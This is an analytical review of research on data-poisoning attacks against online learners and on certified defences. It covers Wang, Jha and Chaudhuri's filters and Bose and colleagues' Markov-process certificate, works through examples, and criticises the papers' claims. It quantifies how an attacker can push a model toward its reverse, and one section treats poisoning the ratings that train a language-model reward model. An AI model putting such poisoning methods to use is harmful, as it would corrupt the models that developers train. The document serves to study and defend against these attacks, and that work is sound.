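In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri study an attacker who knows the whole stream of clean points and may insert a limited number of points anywhere. They prove that a filter limiting only the length of x gives little protection, because the attacker can bring the weights as close as they like to any target model by appending points that move the weights straight towards it. Suppose inputs have a length of at most 1, η = 0.1, and the attacker wants to reverse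 a model of length 1. By the inequality in the proof, each poisoned point removes at least 1.8% of the remaining distance, so 37 points halve it and 242 reduce it to a hundredth. These numbers are the same whether 1,000 or a million clean points came before, because the attacker acts last and the learner's steps do not shrink.

The slab filter can prevent such a reversal. In the earlier example with class means (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and a threshold of s = 4, the first feature must lie between 1 and 3 for points labelled +1 and between −3 and −1 for points labelled −1. The first entry of yx is positive in both cases, so no accepted point can lower the first weight, and a weight that starts at zero can't become negative. With a threshold above 8, the filter would accept points that lower this weight.

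The sphere filter of radius 3.5, used alone, lets the attacker reach any target. Its radius exceeds the distance of 2 between each class mean and the origin, so it accepts short inputs in every direction. The slab filter rules out only some targets. In the example, the attacker can still change the second weight, which separates the classes no better than chance.

In experiments on four datasets, the slab filter was the strongest of the three filters. According to the theory, it kept the attacker from reversing the model even when its thresholds kept 70% to 80% of the clean points. All three were fixed, so the attacker could not rotate the slab.

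Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also consider errors over the whole stream, not only in the final model. They compare two tasks in which the attacker may add one poisoned point for every ten clean ones and every input has length at most 1. In one task, the only feature is 1 or −1, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean points because one clean point is enough to undo a poisoned one.

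Each clean input in the second task has 10,000 features, only one of which is nonzero, so a clean point corrects one weight. A poisoned point can lower 1,000 weights at once. Ten clean points raise the sum of all weights by at most 5.2, and one such poisoned point lowers it by at least 15.8. With probability above 99%, the attacker causes errors on at least half of the first million clean points.

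The real datasets followed the same pattern. With 10% poison, the error was lowest on a breast-cancer dataset with nine features and highest on IMDB. Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the clean points mostly worked best, because stricter filters slowed learning too much.

### A certificate against an attacker who watches

These results show when an attacker can reach a target, but for most datasets they do not bound the damage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives such a bound. It assumes that each incoming point comes from the attacker with probability ε and is otherwise a fresh draw from the clean distribution. Because ε is a share of all points, ten poisoned points per 100 clean ones correspond to ε = 1/11.

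The attacker sees the current model θ and the full history, then picks a point z from a feasible set F. The learner uses a fixed rule to update the model to θ′. The distribution of θ′ depends only on θ and z, so the parameters form a Markov process. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of some harm J(θ), such as the model's loss on clean data.

Controlling a Markov process to maximize its average reward is a linear program. Its unknown is a joint distribution of θ and z, which describes how often each model occurs and how the attacker responds to it. The objective, the average of J(θ), is linear in this distribution. The constraints require the updated model θ′ to have the same distribution as θ. The program is infinite because there are infinitely many possible models, each with its own constraint.

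The dual program assigns a multiplier to each constraint, which amounts to a function V(θ) (λ in the paper). Theorem 1 states that for any such function, the long-run average harm is at most

B = max over θ and z ∈ F of { J(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) }

where E is the expectation over whether the point is poisoned and over the clean data. Bose and colleagues obtain this from weak duality, but a direct proof is also short. By the definition of B, whatever the attacker does in round t,

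E[J(θ_t)] ≤ B + E[V(θ_t)] − E[V(θ_(t+1))]

When we add this up over T rounds, all the V terms cancel except the first and the last. Dividing by T gives

average harm ≤ B + (E[V(θ_1)] − E[V(θ_(T+1))])/T

If V has a lower limit, the last term cannot stay above zero as T grows, which proves the theorem.

We can think of V as an estimate of the future harm that the current model makes possible. An attacker may accept less harm now to reach a model that is easier to damage later, and the change in V accounts for this. The bound is valid for any V, though a bad choice makes it loose. When strong duality holds, the lowest bound over all functions V equals the worst case.

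### Estimating a mean

The maximum in the theorem runs over all models and all permitted points, so computing it can be hard. For a learner who estimates a mean, a quadratic V makes it easy. Take one-dimensional data with a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The learner updates its estimate by

θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z

The attacker controls 10% of the points, each of which must lie between −3 and 3, and wants to maximise the squared error θ². With V(θ) = aθ², the expression inside the maximum is

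(1 − 0.19a)θ² + 0.018a·θz + 0.001a·z² + 0.009a

If a is below 5.26, this grows without limit as θ increases, and the bound is infinite. The best choice is a = 7.47. The worst point is then z = 3 (or −3 for a negative estimate), which gives

−0.419θ² + 0.403θ + 0.134

This reaches its maximum of 0.231 at θ = 0.48, so no attacker can push the long-run mean squared error above that value, however closely they watch the learner.

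An attacker who ignores the learner and always sends z = 3 causes an error of 0.18. An adaptive attacker can do better by sending 3 when the estimate is positive and −3 when it is negative, which amplifies whatever error the clean data happen to produce. The true worst case thus lies between 0.18 and 0.231. The same calculation for other step sizes gives:

| Step size η | Error without attack | Error if the attacker always sends 3 | Certificate | Points needed to halve an initial error |
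|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.231 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 69 |

With small steps, the estimate hardly fluctuates, so the attacker gains little by watching it. Both the attack and the certificate approach 0.09, the square of the 0.3 shift that the poison causes in the overall mean. Small steps also slow learning, which a long-run average does not measure.

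For data with d features, V(θ) becomes θᵀAθ + bᵀθ, where A is a matrix and b is a vector. The inner problem then maximises a quadratic function subject to a limit on the attacker's distance from the mean. Its dual has one more multiplier, ν, and minimising over A, b and ν together is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The printed theorem's matrix condition has a sign error in its νI term, so no choice of A and ν can satisfy it as written.

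Bose and colleagues also propose defending the learner by adding Gaussian noise to each update, and they use the certificate to choose the shape of the noise. They tuned the noise on ten random bell-shaped distributions with 20 features, then tested it on 50 others. They report that the learner was significantly more accurate under attack with the tuned noise than with no defence.

The certificate does not explain this gain. In the one-dimensional example, noise of variance S adds 0.01a·S to the bound, where a must be positive. Noise never lowers the bound in the general formula either. The published tuning algorithm minimises a weighted sum of this bound and a penalty on the amount of noise, so it should set the noise to zero. Either the reported improvement has another explanation, or the experiments used a different procedure.

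### A classifier with one feature

For classification, the attacker's objective is the average hinge loss on a target distribution, usually the clean data. In the one-feature example, every clean point has yx = 1 and the filter accepts poisoned points with yx between −5 and 7. Suppose the learner uses online gradient descent without a penalty and the attacker supplies ten points for every 100 clean ones. With one weight, we can choose V by hand:

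V(θ) = (1.1/η) · max(0, 1 − θ)²

When θ is below 1, write u = 1 − θ for the clean loss. A clean point, which arrives with probability 10/11, reduces u by η. A poisoned point arrives with probability 1/11 and increases u by at most 5η. Hence

E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) ≤ −u + 3.5η

Adding the clean loss u leaves 3.5η. When θ is 1 or more, the clean loss is zero and V rises by at most 2.5η on average. The long-run clean loss is therefore at most 3.5η, or 0.035 for η = 0.01.

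The 2017 certificate for the same data and budget was 0.60, but it applied to a learner that trains on the whole dataset at once. The new bound is lower because J contains only the loss on clean data. With 19 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, the same argument gives 57.5η. The certificate is then useful only with much smaller steps, because the clean data barely outweigh the poison.

A simpler choice of V shows how the two certificates are related. For a fixed model w, let V(θ) be the squared distance from θ to w, divided by 2η(1 − ε). The proof of Theorem 1 then becomes the regret argument for gradient descent, and the bound is the dual upper bound U(w) plus a term proportional to η. The budget in U is ε/(1 − ε), the ratio of poisoned to clean points, and the clean loss is averaged over the distribution instead of a sample. The dual upper bound therefore also holds against an adaptive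 attacker, up to the extra term, but it still includes the loss on the poisoned points.

### Relaxing the general case

With many features, nobody can find V by hand. Bose and colleagues again use a quadratic V. Their learner minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², and all inputs have a length of at most 1. The update is

θ′ = (1 − λη)θ + η·yx if y⟨θ, x⟩ ≤ 1, and θ′ = (1 − λη)θ otherwise

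If the first model has a length of at most 1/λ, all later ones do too. The penalty therefore replaces an explicit cap on the weights.

The difficulty is that each clean point changes the model only if its loss is positive, which depends on θ. To find the worst θ, the defender needs a yes-or-no variable q_i for each of the N clean points, and there are up to 2^N combinations. The derivation deals with this in four steps:

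1. Treat the cases in which the attacker's own point does and does not change the model separately, and keep the higher bound.
2. Let each q_i take any value between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each product of q_i and a weight with its McCormick envelope.
4. Replace the resulting maximisation with its dual, so that the defender can minimise over the multipliers and V at the same time.

The final problem is convex and still gives an upper bound, but the relaxations in the second and third steps may make that bound much larger than the exact maximum. Restricting V to quadratic functions also loosens the bound. In the one-feature example, V was flat above θ = 1, and a single quadratic function cannot have that shape.

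### Testing the classifier certificate

Bose and colleagues tested this certificate on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used an existing neural network to turn each image into features, then reduced the features to 30 dimensions and scaled them to a length of at most 1. The attacker controlled between 1% and 5% of the points.

The certificate depends on the clean distribution, which an online learner does not know in advance. The defender therefore chooses the step size and the penalty on related tasks, by minimising

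clean loss + κ · certificate

averaged over those tasks, where κ sets the importance of robustness. To prepare for telling ones from sevens, for example, they used four other pairs of digits. They searched five step sizes from 0.00005 to 0.005 and five penalties from 0.003 to 0.06.

Three kinds of attack provided lower bounds. One took a single large gradient step to find a harmful point for the current model, another took several small steps, and the third flipped the label of an existing point. The test loss under the most harmful of these attacks always stayed below the certified bound. Bose and colleagues plot the gap but don't give numerical values for it. None of the three attacks involves planning ahead, so an attacker who does little harm now in order to do more later might come closer to the bound.

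They also applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings of language model responses. Ratings like these can be used to train a reward model, which scores responses to guide the training of a language model. The experiment used a linear reward model on 30 features from an existing language network, with separate runs for helpfulness and correctness. Ratings from 0 to 4 were converted to labels from −1 to 1, so a middle rating of 2 became 0. The hinge loss for a label of 0 is 1 for any model, so the model learns nothing from that example.

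In both sets of experiments, the settings chosen with the certificate had lower certificates and lower losses under attack than the "No Defense" settings, which Bose and colleagues chose arbitrarily. A fairer comparison would use settings tuned for clean accuracy alone, since a defender would normally do at least that. The results show that a poor step size or penalty can make a learner vulnerable, but not how much using the certificate improves on ordinary tuning.

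### Bursts, slow starts and larger models

The bound for inputs of limited length is consistent with the earlier theorem that 37 poisoned points can take a model halfway to its reverse, because the two results make different assumptions about when the attacker can act. In the theorem, the attacker can insert all their points in a row at the end of the stream, whereas Bose and colleagues assume that each point is poisoned independently with probability ε. When ε is 5%, a run of 37 poisoned points practically never happens. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who creates many accounts and uses them all on one day, just before the developer releases the model.

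The long-run average can also hide large early errors. For the mean estimate with η = 0.1, if the first guess is off by 2, V(θ_1) is about 30, so the bound on the average error over the first 1,000 points is 0.261 instead of 0.231. The effect of the initial weights may last much longer for the classifiers, because the penalty alone needs about 1/(λη) updates to shrink those weights to 37% of their size. That is 3,333 updates at the largest values of λ and η in the search and 6.7 million at the smallest.

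The tuning also assumes that future tasks resemble those the defender used to choose the settings. If they don't, the average certificate over the old tasks is not a reliable guide to the certificate on a new task.

The interval bounds in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) follow every possible update, so they hold even when the attacker chooses each poisoned point after seeing the current model, as long as no batch contains more poison than the bound allows. Bose and colleagues nevertheless group this work with earlier certificates that they describe as limited to attackers who do not adapt. Unlike the bound from V, the interval bounds loosen as training goes on.

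Theorem 1 applies to any update rule, including the training of a neural network, but the defender would need both a good V and a reliable upper limit on the maximum over all models and points. Bose and colleagues suggest that AI systems might find a suitable V, since researchers have already used them to discover Lyapunov functions, which prove in a similar way that a dynamical system is stable. Even with a suitable V, bounding the maximum for a network with millions of weights remains a non-convex optimisation problem.
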